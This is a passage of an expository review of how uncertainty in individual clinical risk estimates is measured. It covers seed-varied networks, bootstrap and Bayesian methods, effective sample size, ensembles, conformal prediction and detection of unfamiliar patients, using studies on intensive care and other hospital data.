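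Outcome uncertainty follows that pattern mostly because m(1 − m) is largest when m is 50%. Estimate uncertainty, Var(Θ), can never exceed m(1 − m), so estimates can vary more in the middle of the scale, but the variance there can still be zero, as it is for the well-studied patient. Dusenberry and colleagues plotted the spread of their models' estimates against the average for each patient and found no simple linear relationship. They conclude that one cannot predict a patient's spread from the average.

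Using closeness to 50% as the measure of uncertainty does most harm when outcomes are rare. If every estimate is below 50%, ranking patients by closeness to 50% is the same as ranking them by risk. With the invented hospital's three-value score, a rule that flags the fifth of patients closest to 50% would flag all 200 patients at 40%, including 72 of the 150 who were readmitted. The decision to call these patients would change only if their estimates were 20 points too high. The rule would not flag the 200 patients exactly on the threshold, and it would treat the low-risk patient with the 80-fold range as one of the most certain cases. If the hospital also hid flagged scores, almost half of its readmissions would drop off the work list.

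Even better measures don't always separate the two uncertainties cleanly. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which estimates of the two were almost perfectly correlated. Measures meant for estimate uncertainty predicted disagreement between human annotators, which reflects noise in the data, about as well as measures meant for outcome uncertainty did.

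### Two hundred networks and one random seed

Dusenberry and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk of dying in hospital can vary among neural networks trained on the same records. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their model was a recurrent neural network, which read each patient's medicines, laboratory results and clinical notes in time order, in one-day blocks. After tuning its settings, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training.

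The 200 copies of the network were almost indistinguishable by the usual measures. On test patients, their average AUROC was 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and their average ECE was 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004), so these figures would give a hospital little reason to prefer one copy over another. Yet the highest and lowest risk estimates for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. Two typical copies would differ by less than the highest and lowest of 200, and many patients had much smaller spreads.

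The networks also led to different decisions. The researchers gave each network its own risk threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths, and recorded which patients it placed above that threshold. They show one patient on whom the networks agreed and another on whom they split, so the decision for the second patient would depend on which network the hospital installed.

Uncertainty was higher on average in patients who died than in those who survived. Uncertainty and the death rate both rose steadily with age, from newborns through four adult age groups, and both were slightly higher in women than in men. Copies of the model that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44). Dusenberry and colleagues warn that random variation in training could harm some groups without showing up in overall performance. Part of the age pattern may again arise because estimates near zero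 have little room to vary and older patients have fewer of them. Whatever the cause, a flag based on the spread of estimates would more often mark older patients and those who go on to die.

All 200 networks learned from the same patients, so changing only the seed leaves out other reasons a model could be wrong. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that many popular methods capture only this randomness in training. They miss the variation due to which patients were sampled, and so understate the uncertainty in a model's estimates. Kompa and colleagues did vary the patients by resampling heart disease data, but they used a much simpler model.

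### What more data can reduce

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty in a risk estimate into three parts. *Estimation uncertainty* comes from having a limited number of patients, so another sample of the same size would give different weights. *Model uncertainty* comes from the developers' choices, such as whether to use regression or decision trees. *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences between settings in how staff measure and record data and in which patients a hospital treats.

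The study's example is the diagnosis of ovarian cancer, not hospital risk scoring. Its models estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, and a risk of 10% or more is a common threshold for referral to specialised surgery. The study used 100 patients from Leuven in Belgium as a fixed test set. It combined 33 modelling approaches, six ways of defining or filling in the data, and three hospitals as the source of training patients (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), for a total of 594 combinations. Training each combination on 100 random samples of synthetic patients, modelled on the real ones, gave 59,400 models, each of which produced a risk estimate for every test patient. The study repeated this at three training sizes.

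The table shows two measures averaged over the 100 patients. The 95% range is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's estimates. The minority share is the proportion of models that put the patient on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from most models, so it can't exceed 50%.

| Training patients | 95% range, only the sample varies | 95% range, everything varies | Minority share, only the sample varies | Minority share, everything varies |
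|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminates estimation uncertainty but barely reduces the other kinds. The average AUROC stayed at 0.92–0.93 throughout, so the usual performance figures would not have revealed the uncertainty. A confidence interval that reflects only sample size would also have missed most of the spread. The published guideline for the basic regression model called for 359 patients, so even a sample of 400 was large enough by that standard.

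Several features of the study affect the size of these numbers. The cancer was common, at 37% of tumours, and ranges in percentage points are narrower for rarer events. Among the 59,400 models, AUROCs ran from 0.79 to 0.98 at the smallest size, and some models had no clinical value, so part of the 46-point range reflects models that a careful team would have rejected. However, Barreñada and colleagues kept the same six candidate variables throughout and expect that they underestimated the full uncertainty.

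A newer study, also of diagnosis, allows a rough check on how much bad models matter. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The AUROCs were 0.81–0.84, but a random forest estimated one patient's risk at 3% and a neural network estimated it at 37%. The random forest was poorly calibrated, and ordinary regression gave 36%, close to the neural network's estimate. Differences among the better-calibrated models were smaller but could still matter. Another patient had estimates of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the study's 2% threshold.

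Collecting more data is not always enough to remove uncertainty about a patient's risk. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty in an estimate remains no matter how much more of the same kind of data a model gets, though a single observation from a different source can remove it. A hospital without a dialysis unit is a plausible parallel. Ten more years of its own discharge records would teach a model almost nothing about dialysis patients, but records from a hospital that treats them would help.

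A prediction model can improve outcomes across a population even when its estimate for any one person is very uncertain. Barreñada and colleagues consider that benefit enough to justify using the model, but they want doctors to be cautious when discussing a single estimate with a patient.

### Whether a patient has one true risk

Calling a risk estimate uncertain seems to presuppose a true risk that the estimate may miss, and some researchers deny that one exists. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) starts from a 1995 comparison of two intensive care mortality models, APACHE II and MPM II, on 11,320 patients. The models were similar in ranking and calibration, and their average estimates differed by only one percentage point. But the two estimates differed by more than 20 points for 19.8% of patients and by 10 to 20 points for another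 19.1%.

Stern argues that neither model has to be wrong about those patients. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, and they share only three: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen. The models therefore place the same patient in different groups, each with its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. In the invented hospital, for example, a dialysis patient in the middle group has a 15% risk as one of 200 patients with the same score and a 35% risk as one of the 40 on dialysis, and both figures are correct.

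Stern also gives a small example in which three of six patients have the event. The patients are split into a high-risk group of three with two events and a low-risk group of three with one. There are nine ways to do this, all with the same calibration and ranking performance, and no patient is in the same group every time.

Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, argue that perfect prediction for individuals assumes that individual risks exist in the relevant sense, and that it will fail for practical, epistemic, conceptual and ontological reasons. Ahlbom (2020), in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, found their case against certain prediction convincing. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, uses "deep" risk to mean the final value a patient's risk would settle at if one kept adding detail about the patient, and sees little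 evidence for such a value. The more precisely one describes a patient, the fewer others match, until none do.

Even if the objection holds, Var(Θ) can measure uncertainty about a definite quantity once the information is fixed. Dawid holds that a risk is always relative to the information the forecaster uses. Once a hospital has decided which variables its model uses, the risk is the frequency of the event among patients with the same recorded values, and an estimate of that frequency can be wrong. He cites a proof that if two forecasters use the same information, and their estimates are calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out, they must come to agree over a long enough series of cases. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding those estimates or determine the value for any single patient.

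Disagreement between models can be tested. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure one person's probability, but anyone with enough data can measure the average in a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong. For example, researchers could count the deaths among patients whose risk of death is more than 20 percentage points higher under APACHE II than under MPM II. The death rate can't match both models' averages, so at least one model is wrong for that group, even if each is well calibrated overall.

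Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, drops the idea of a true risk. A probability is the output of a prediction method, and it is useful if the predictions add up to the number of events in the groups that matter to the decision, which are those where every event has the same value to the decision-maker. A hospital that considers all readmissions equally bad needs its estimates to add up among the patients it might call, whether or not any of them has a true risk. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that calibration still doesn't show which group is the right one for a given patient. That is correct, so Höltgen's reply works only by giving up the idea of a single true risk.

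Estimate uncertainty, in the narrower sense, means that the estimate may be far from the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same record. The two intensive care models could both be right in this sense, each for its own variables. Dusenberry and colleagues' 200 networks could not all be right, because they used the same variables from the same records, and a group of patients with identical records has only one death rate. Most of the estimates in a 57.5-point spread must therefore be wrong. A single patient's outcome can't show which ones, because the patient will either die or survive. A hospital can check only whether the estimates are less accurate for flagged patients as a group than for the rest.

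## How uncertainty is computed for one patient

To flag unreliable estimates, a hospital needs a measure of reliability for each patient's estimate. Most methods build many versions of a model and measure how much the versions' estimates for the same patient differ. Each method builds its versions differently, so each detects only some of the ways an estimate can be wrong. Conformal prediction instead uses the known outcomes of earlier patients to rule out some outcomes for a new patient.

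### Bootstrap refitting

The bootstrap imitates what would have happened if the developers had collected a different set of patients. The analyst draws a sample of the same size from the original data, putting each patient back after each draw, so some patients appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst repeats every step of building the model on that sample, including the choice of variables, and uses the new model to estimate the risk of the patient in question. After several hundred repeats, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the patient's interval.

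Riley and colleagues show how much the interval depends on the amount of data. They used GUSTO-1, a trial dataset of 40,830 people with heart attacks, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a regression with eight candidate variables to all of them, then did the same with a random 500, of whom 35 had died. They built 10,000 bootstrap versions of each model and estimated the risk of the same five patients. The model built on 500 patients had much wider intervals. It gave one patient a 24% risk of death, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, so the data fitted a fairly low risk about as well as one above 50%.

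Every bootstrap version uses the same variables, the same modelling approach and the same hospital's records, so the interval omits any error they share. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, differences in those choices caused most of the variation in estimates once there were 10,000 training patients. For one patient, the 95% range of the estimates spanned 99 points. The interval also doesn't correct for miscalibration. If a model overestimates risk at a new hospital, its bootstrap versions probably will too, and a narrow interval will surround an estimate that is too high.

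The main drawback is the computing required. Fitting a regression 1,000 times is quick, but fitting a large neural network 1,000 times may not be feasible. Someone must also store all the versions and run them for every new patient. Most published models come as a single equation. Riley and colleagues ask developers to release the bootstrap versions too or, for a regression, the variances and covariances of its weights. A formula can compute the interval from these variances and covariances without refitting the model.

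A hospital that buys a proprietary score usually gets neither. It can still draw a calibration curve on its own patients and read off the confidence interval at a given estimate. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, the interval at an estimated recurrence risk of 80% was 78% to 100%. That interval is the same for everyone with an 80% estimate, however unusual their records, so it can't show which of them to flag.

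### Effective sample size

An interval is hard to judge without some sense of how much evidence lies behind it. *Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the uncertainty as a number of patients instead. Suppose a doctor had followed N* patients with the same recorded characteristics and simply counted how many had the event. N* is the number at which that count would be exactly as uncertain as the model's estimate:

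N* = p(1 − p) / Var(p)

Here p is the risk estimate and Var(p) is its variance across versions of the model. For the 18% patient, whose five estimates ran from 9% to 31%, the effective sample size is 0.148 / 0.0061, or about 24 patients. It is 3 for the rare patient at 50%, whose estimates ran from 10% to 90%, and 21 for the low-risk patient at 2%. The 2% and 18% estimates therefore have about equally little support, even though the variance of the 2% estimate is less than one-sixth as large. For the heart attack patient at 24%, treating the interval as four standard deviations wide gives an effective sample size of roughly 12, out of 500 patients in the data.

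The original formula covered only regression models. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended it to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025) by estimating Var(p) with a bootstrap. They recommend a variant that keeps the patients' records as they are, uses the fitted model to generate new outcomes at random, and refits the model to those outcomes. In simulations with known true values, ordinary resampling gave values far too high for random forests and too low for neural networks. The variant was more accurate for all five types of model tested. They tuned each model's settings once and held them fixed, which a real developer would not do.

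They then fitted the five models to the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-1.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression with shrunken weights) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

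On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83, so comparing them by AUROC alone, as is usual, would have missed a 600-fold difference in median effective sample size. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, withholding estimates with an effective sample size below 10. With this random forest, that would leave more than three quarters of patients without a score.

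Part of regression's advantage comes from its assumptions. It fits one smooth formula to everybody, so even patients quite unlike the one in question help determine that patient's estimate. This is how some patients at very low risk reached an effective sample size of 63,125, more than the whole dataset. If the formula is wrong for a group of patients, their effective sample size will still be high, because the measure assumes that the model is correct. The measure also leaves out differences between developers' choices, as Thomassen and colleagues acknowledge.

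Researchers have suggested telling patients that their predicted risk is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age and with similar other illnesses. They expect a patient might then ask, "but were any of them women?" The method requires refitting the model 200 or more times during development and installing a stripped-down copy of each version alongside the main model.

### Bayesian models

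A Bayesian model gives every possible set of weights a probability. Its developers choose a prior distribution, for example one in which most weights are close to zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the patient data to give a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The computer draws many sets of weights from the posterior and calculates the patient's risk under each. The mean of these risks is the patient's risk estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

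Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, tested this on the records of 8,439 people with cancer. The outcome was an emergency visit or hospital admission within 30 days of starting chemotherapy, which 15.5% had. The best Bayesian model had an AUROC of 0.807, and an ordinary regression on the same 760 variables had 0.806, so adding uncertainty estimates did not make the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

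The study set the threshold at 16%, close to the event rate, though Riley and colleagues report it as 20%. If the range within one standard deviation of a patient's estimate crossed the threshold, the patient was treated as too uncertain to classify automatically. By this rule the model could classify 72% of patients. With 95% intervals it could classify only 54%, leaving staff to judge 460 of every 1,000 discharged patients. Across all the thresholds and interval widths tested, the share it could classify ranged from 28% to 93%. The number of flagged patients therefore depends heavily on these two settings, which the hospital would have to choose.

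The estimates were less certain for Black patients, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points against 3.9 for White patients. The researchers' favoured explanation is that the study included only 233 Black patients. Black patients also had the outcome more often (22% against 14%), and estimates nearer 50% have more room to vary. By the effective sample size formula, that difference in risk would widen the spread by about a fifth, but the median standard deviation was two thirds larger for Black patients. A flag would therefore probably mark Black patients more often under either rule. Small numbers don't explain every gap of this kind, since patients with stage IV cancer had the most uncertain estimates of any stage but were the largest group.

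Like the bootstrap, a Bayesian model captures the uncertainty that comes from limited data, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of variables, modelling approach or hospital. Its results also depend on the prior. Fanconi and colleagues found that changing the prior lowered the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.769. They also bootstrapped the ordinary regression and got results comparable to their best Bayesian model, so a hospital that already has a good regression may not need to replace it.

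The posterior can be calculated exactly only for the simplest neural networks, so developers approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes two main ways to do this. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, which doubles the number of values the network must learn. Markov chain sampling stays closer to the true posterior but takes much longer. Variational inference can produce poorly calibrated predictions. Fanconi and colleagues' variational version had an ECE of 0.242, against 0.006 for their best model, and it often overestimated the risk.

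### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

To build a deep ensemble, developers train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points, average their risk estimates and use the spread of those estimates to measure uncertainty. Dusenberry and colleagues used 200 networks, but five is more typical. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the gold standard for neural networks, because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions that fit the data equally well. The spread does not capture uncertainty from anything the networks share, including the patients they were trained on.

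Five members give a rough measure of spread. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from five of them is typically off by about 35%, compared with 5% for 200. With only five, some patients would get a flag, or miss one, by chance.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network. A common way to reduce this is to train only the final part of the network several times. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods on retinal images, trained five small classifiers on top of one fixed network. This takes much less computation, but all five classifiers share any errors from the fixed network.

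Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Developers train many networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. They normally turn dropout off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient's data through the network many times, and record how much the estimate changes. *Beyond Accuracy* used 50 runs per image, where earlier benchmarks had used 5 or 10. A hospital can apply the method to a network it already has, as long as that network was trained with dropout. However, the spread of the estimates depends partly on the dropout rate, which developers choose for other reasons, and every run uses a variation of the same trained network.

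### Language models that read the record

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, tried a method that needs no access to a model's internals. They turned the coded records of Stanford patients into plain text and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient would move to intensive care that day. They asked each question five times and measured how much the answers disagreed. Five answers allow only three levels of disagreement (5–0, 4–1 and 3–2), so the measure is coarse.

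Disagreement was also poor at separating GPT-4's wrong answers from its right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored between 0.34 and 0.69 across ten outcomes. Pooling the two models' answers raised the score for most outcomes, up to 0.85 for high potassium, but the pooled predictions for high potassium ranked patients worse than chance. Each test had only about 100 records. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

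In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a clinical-note model to produce uncertainty estimates. They fine-tune a language model already trained on medical text to predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of discharge. They then freeze the model, so that it turns each note into a fixed list of numbers, and train several small classifiers on those numbers. The average of the classifiers' predictions is the risk estimate, p. CURA defines uncertainty, u, as the entropy of p, scaled so that it is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and 1 when p is 50%.

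The training minimises the sum of three penalties. The base penalty is the usual one for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The individual penalty compares u with the model's error on that patient:

−(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u)

Here a is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. For an estimated 2% risk of death, u is 0.14. If the patient survives, a is 0.98 and the penalty is 0.19. If the patient dies, a is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.92, ten times as large. Training with this penalty discourages very low estimates for the kinds of patient who sometimes die.

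The cohort penalty pulls p towards the event rate among the training patients with the most similar notes. It has more weight when outcomes in that group are mixed. The weight is 0.88 for a group in which 30% died and 0.08 for one in which 1% died, multiplied by a constant that the developers set. Wang and colleagues show that adding this penalty is the same as softening the training labels. With the constant at 1, the label for a patient from the 30% group becomes 0.67 instead of 1 if they died, and 0.14 instead of 0 if they survived.

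Most of the gain came from the individual penalty. For seven-day mortality, it reduced log-loss from 0.120 to 0.077. The cohort penalty alone reduced it to 0.118, and the two together reduced it to 0.075. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Running CURA takes little more computation than running the original model.

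### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a risk estimate into a set of outcomes. For readmission, the set can contain "readmitted", "not readmitted", both, or neither. A set with both means that the method can't rule out either outcome. The conformal guarantee is the promised frequency with which the sets contain the true outcome.

The hospital needs calibration data, meaning patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use to build the model. For each of them, an analyst computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who was readmitted despite an estimate of 12% has a score of 0.88. For a 90% guarantee and n calibration patients, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. A new patient's set then includes every outcome whose score would be at or below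 the cut-off. If the new patients are like the calibration patients, then

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 90%

This holds for any model, even a bad one, and for any number of calibration patients. A bad model produces more sets with both outcomes. The method needs no refitting and no access to the model, so a hospital could apply it to a proprietary score. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, which is a serious problem when the outcome is uncommon.

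Suppose the invented hospital calibrates on 1,000 earlier discharges, 150 of them readmitted, and gets a cut-off of about 0.70. A patient's set then includes "readmitted" only if the estimate is at least 30%, and "not readmitted" only if it is at most 70%. Of the next 1,000 patients, 150 are readmitted. The estimates for 100 of these are below 30%, so their sets wrongly contain only "not readmitted". The sets are correct for the other 900 patients, which meets the 90% guarantee, even though only a third of the readmitted patients have a correct set.

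*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found the same pattern in photographs of skin lesions. Overall, the prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis at least as often as guaranteed, but only because they exceeded the guaranteed rate for common moles. They fell below it for every other type of lesion, including melanoma.

Calibrating each outcome separately fixes this problem. The method is also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The analyst finds one cut-off from the 150 readmitted calibration patients and another from the 850 who were not readmitted. The guarantee then holds within each group. In the invented hospital, suppose the set now includes "readmitted" when the estimate is at least 6% and "not readmitted" when it is at most 28%.

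| Set | Patients, one cut-off | Of whom readmitted | Patients, separate cut-offs | Of whom readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not readmitted | 880 | 100 | 375 | 15 |
| Both | 120 | 50 | 485 | 80 |
| Readmitted | 0 | 0 | 140 | 55 |

Both versions give 100 patients a wrong set. With separate cut-offs, 15 of them are readmitted patients whose set contained only "not readmitted", and 85 are patients who stayed well although their set contained only "readmitted". But almost half of all patients now get a set with both outcomes, which doesn't help a doctor. The 18% patient's set changes from "not readmitted" to both outcomes.

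Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, compared a single cut-off with separate cut-offs on 15 datasets, including one of 101,766 hospital admissions. With a single cut-off, the share of rare cases whose set contained the true outcome fell below 1% in the worst case. Separate cut-offs raised that share by 61.7 percentage points on average. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested separate cut-offs on drug compounds rather than patients. On one dataset, where 16% of compounds were in the rare class, they raised the share from 38.9% to 89.4%, but the average set grew from 1.12 outcomes to 1.49.

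For a 90% guarantee, separate calibration needs at least nine patients who were readmitted; with fewer, every patient's set must include "readmitted". The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital's patients or practice change after calibration, and such changes can also cause calibration drift.

A conformal set of this kind also depends only on the risk estimate. It is equivalent to a pair of thresholds on that estimate, here 6% and 28%, so the well-studied patient and the rare patient, both at 50%, would get the same set. With Singh and colleagues' scoring rule, an empty set can only mean that the estimate fell in a certain middle band, though they interpret it as a sign of an unusual patient. A hospital can therefore use conformal sets to learn how often the listed outcomes will include the true one, but not which estimates are unreliable.

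### Comparisons on hospital records

No method consistently performs best. Ensembles usually do at least as well as Monte Carlo dropout, and new methods tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. The most direct evidence comes from two studies that ran ensembles and dropout on the same predictions. Chen and colleagues used coded records from 6,739 Stanford patients, and Wang and colleagues used clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The table gives the log-loss for five of their outcomes.

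| Outcome | Baseline model | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay over 7 days (Chen and colleagues) | 1.525 | 0.875 | 1.366 | – |
| Same-day intensive care transfer (Chen and colleagues) | 0.427 | 0.329 | 0.443 | – |
| Death within 7 days of discharge (Wang and colleagues) | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.075 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge (Wang and colleagues) | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.230 | 0.146 |
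| Death in hospital (Wang and colleagues) | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.124 |

The ensemble beat dropout in every row, by a wide margin in Chen and colleagues' study and a small one in Wang and colleagues'. But it did not always rank patients better than the baseline. For death within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.869 and the baseline's was 0.881.

These results look weaker when compared with giving every patient a 50% risk, which produces a log-loss of 0.69. Even the ensemble did worse than that for long stays. For low platelets and high potassium, Chen and colleagues' single network and dropout both had a log-loss of 0.69, which suggests that the network had failed to learn anything. The ensemble's large gains on these two outcomes (to 0.14 and 0.18) probably come from avoiding a failed training run.

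CURA has a similar problem. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89 for death within both seven and 30 days, but its risk estimates were badly calibrated. Since 0.88% of patients died within seven days, a model that gave everyone that risk would have a log-loss of about 0.050, better than CURA's 0.075. At 30 days, giving everyone the average risk would also do better than CURA (0.130 against 0.146). One likely reason for the poor calibration is that the training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which pushes all the estimates up.

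Dropout had its worst result in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), which tested how well each method picks out predictions to withhold. At predicting medical codes from MIMIC records, dropout did worse than choosing at random. The study's own hybrid method did best on that task and also beat dropout at predicting mortality, but by only 2%.

The model can matter as much as the uncertainty method. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* compared a regression with a random forest on 54,473 intensive care stays, using 90% intervals. It paired each patient who died with each patient who survived and checked whether their intervals overlapped.

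| Pairs of one death and one survivor | Regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals apart, right order | 67.8% | 63.7% |
| Intervals apart, wrong order | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Intervals overlap | 17.0% | 28.8% |

The random forest had a higher AUROC (0.814 against 0.772) and made half as many clear mistakes, but it left many more pairs undecided. A hospital mainly concerned with avoiding confident errors would prefer it, but one with few staff to review uncertain cases might not.

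In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) combined vital signs and other records with chest X-rays to predict death in hospital. They trained a Bayesian network to give uncertain predictions for deliberately corrupted records and for patients whose X-ray and record did not seem to match. It was much better than the other methods at identifying predictions to hand to a clinician. They ranked patients by the entropy of the average estimate, as Wang and colleagues did. For a yes-or-no outcome, this gives the same order as ranking by closeness to 50%, so neither study tested whether disagreement between versions of a model identifies the patients whose risk estimates are wrong.

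## Patients unlike those the model learned from

When hospitals began admitting patients with COVID-19 in early 2020, their risk models scored these patients without having learned from any like them. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, use this as an example of when a model's estimates should have been less certain. A patient is unfamiliar to a model if their record differs from the data it learned from. A new treatment protocol, a change in who comes to the hospital or a monitor with a different scale can also make patients unfamiliar.

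Versions of a model that fit the same data often make similar predictions, with high confidence, for patients unlike any in that data. Checking for disagreement between versions can therefore miss these patients, even though the versions can differ where there is no data.

### Confidence without data

A regression multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds. The sum works just as well for values that no training patient ever had. Suppose five versions of a model estimate the risk of readmission from one blood test:

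log-odds of readmission = −1.5 + b × z

Here z is the test result, in standard deviations from the average, and b is 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the version.

| Test result (z) | Lowest of the five estimates | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 points |
| 2 (unusual) | 52.5% | 71.1% | 18.6 points |
| 10 (probably an error) | 99.8% | 99.997% | 0.1 points |

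The five versions give different estimates for the unusual patient at z = 2 but nearly identical ones for the impossible patient at z = 10, so a flag based on the spread of estimates would mark only the first. A flag based on closeness to 50% would fail in the same way.

Neural networks have a similar problem. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a network divides all possible records into regions with different predictions, and that many of these regions extend indefinitely. High confidence therefore extends into areas with no training patients. Averaging several networks widens the uncertain band along the borders between regions but is unlikely to remove the confident areas beyond it.

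*Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) points out that extrapolating beyond the training data can be reasonable. A model that has learned that risk rises with body temperature will give a patient recorded at 100°C an extremely high risk. But a body temperature of 100°C is impossible, so the reading is an error and the patient's real temperature is unknown.

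### Measuring how unusual a record is

Another approach measures how unusual a patient's record is, without using the risk estimate. *Density* methods do this by modeling what the training records look like. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. It learns to rebuild records like those in its training data, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar patient.

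*Distance* methods measure how far a patient is from the training patients. The simplest use the distance to the nearest few. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of which values usually go together. For two standardised blood tests a and b with correlation ρ, its square is:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between the two results is 0.8. A patient with both results two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. A patient with one result two standard deviations above average and the other two below has a distance of 6.3, although neither result is remarkable alone.

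The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural network that builds this kind of measure into the prediction model. It limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distances between patients, and its final layer gives each patient an uncertainty that grows with their distance from the training data.

A *conformity test* uses any of these measures to calculate the share of reference patients who are at least as unusual as the new patient. If that share is small, such as 5% or less, the hospital can treat the new patient as unfamiliar.

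### Tests on intensive care records

Meijerink and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, using the first 48 hours of data to predict death in hospital. They left one group out of the training data, such as patients with a particular diagnosis or all emergency admissions, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group than for ordinary test patients. They used a detection AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. A value below 0.5 means that, given one patient of each kind, the model is usually more confident about the unfamiliar one.

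An ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a bootstrapped regression, which all combine several predictions, scored close to 0.5 for most groups. An autoencoder scored above 0.5 for every group, although it was no better than the others at recognising patients with a new diagnosis. The researchers also multiplied one variable by 10 or 1,000 to imitate a faulty sensor or a typing error. The ensembles, like the five versions of the regression above, became more certain on average. Only the autoencoder reliably became less certain.

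The combined methods gave elective admissions a lower uncertainty than ordinary patients, even though the models had never seen an elective admission. Meijerink and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at an estimate of 50%, so a group that rarely dies probably gets a low uncertainty whatever the model has learned about it. The model did rank the elective patients well, but it ranked emergency admissions less well, and their uncertainty was higher. Meijerink and colleagues consider this link between uncertainty and poor performance more important than detecting that a patient is unfamiliar.

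The next study did not reproduce the link. Ulmer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tested more methods on MIMIC-III and on 38,072 stays from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. The models were barely better than chance at recognising emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. Their mortality AUROC for these patients was only 0.71–0.74, compared with about 0.85 overall. If a hospital had started admitting emergency patients, the models would have given them poor estimates with high confidence. The earlier team had given deaths extra weight in training, which affects which patients' estimates fall near 50%. This may explain the difference, in which case hospitals can't rely on the warning because it depends on how the model was trained.

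Ulmer and colleagues also treated each database as unfamiliar to a model trained on the other. The density methods were the best at telling the two databases apart, and a plot showed that they hardly overlapped. Yet models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. A flag for unfamiliar patients would therefore have marked many people whose estimates were about as good as anyone's and missed the emergency admissions whose estimates were poor.

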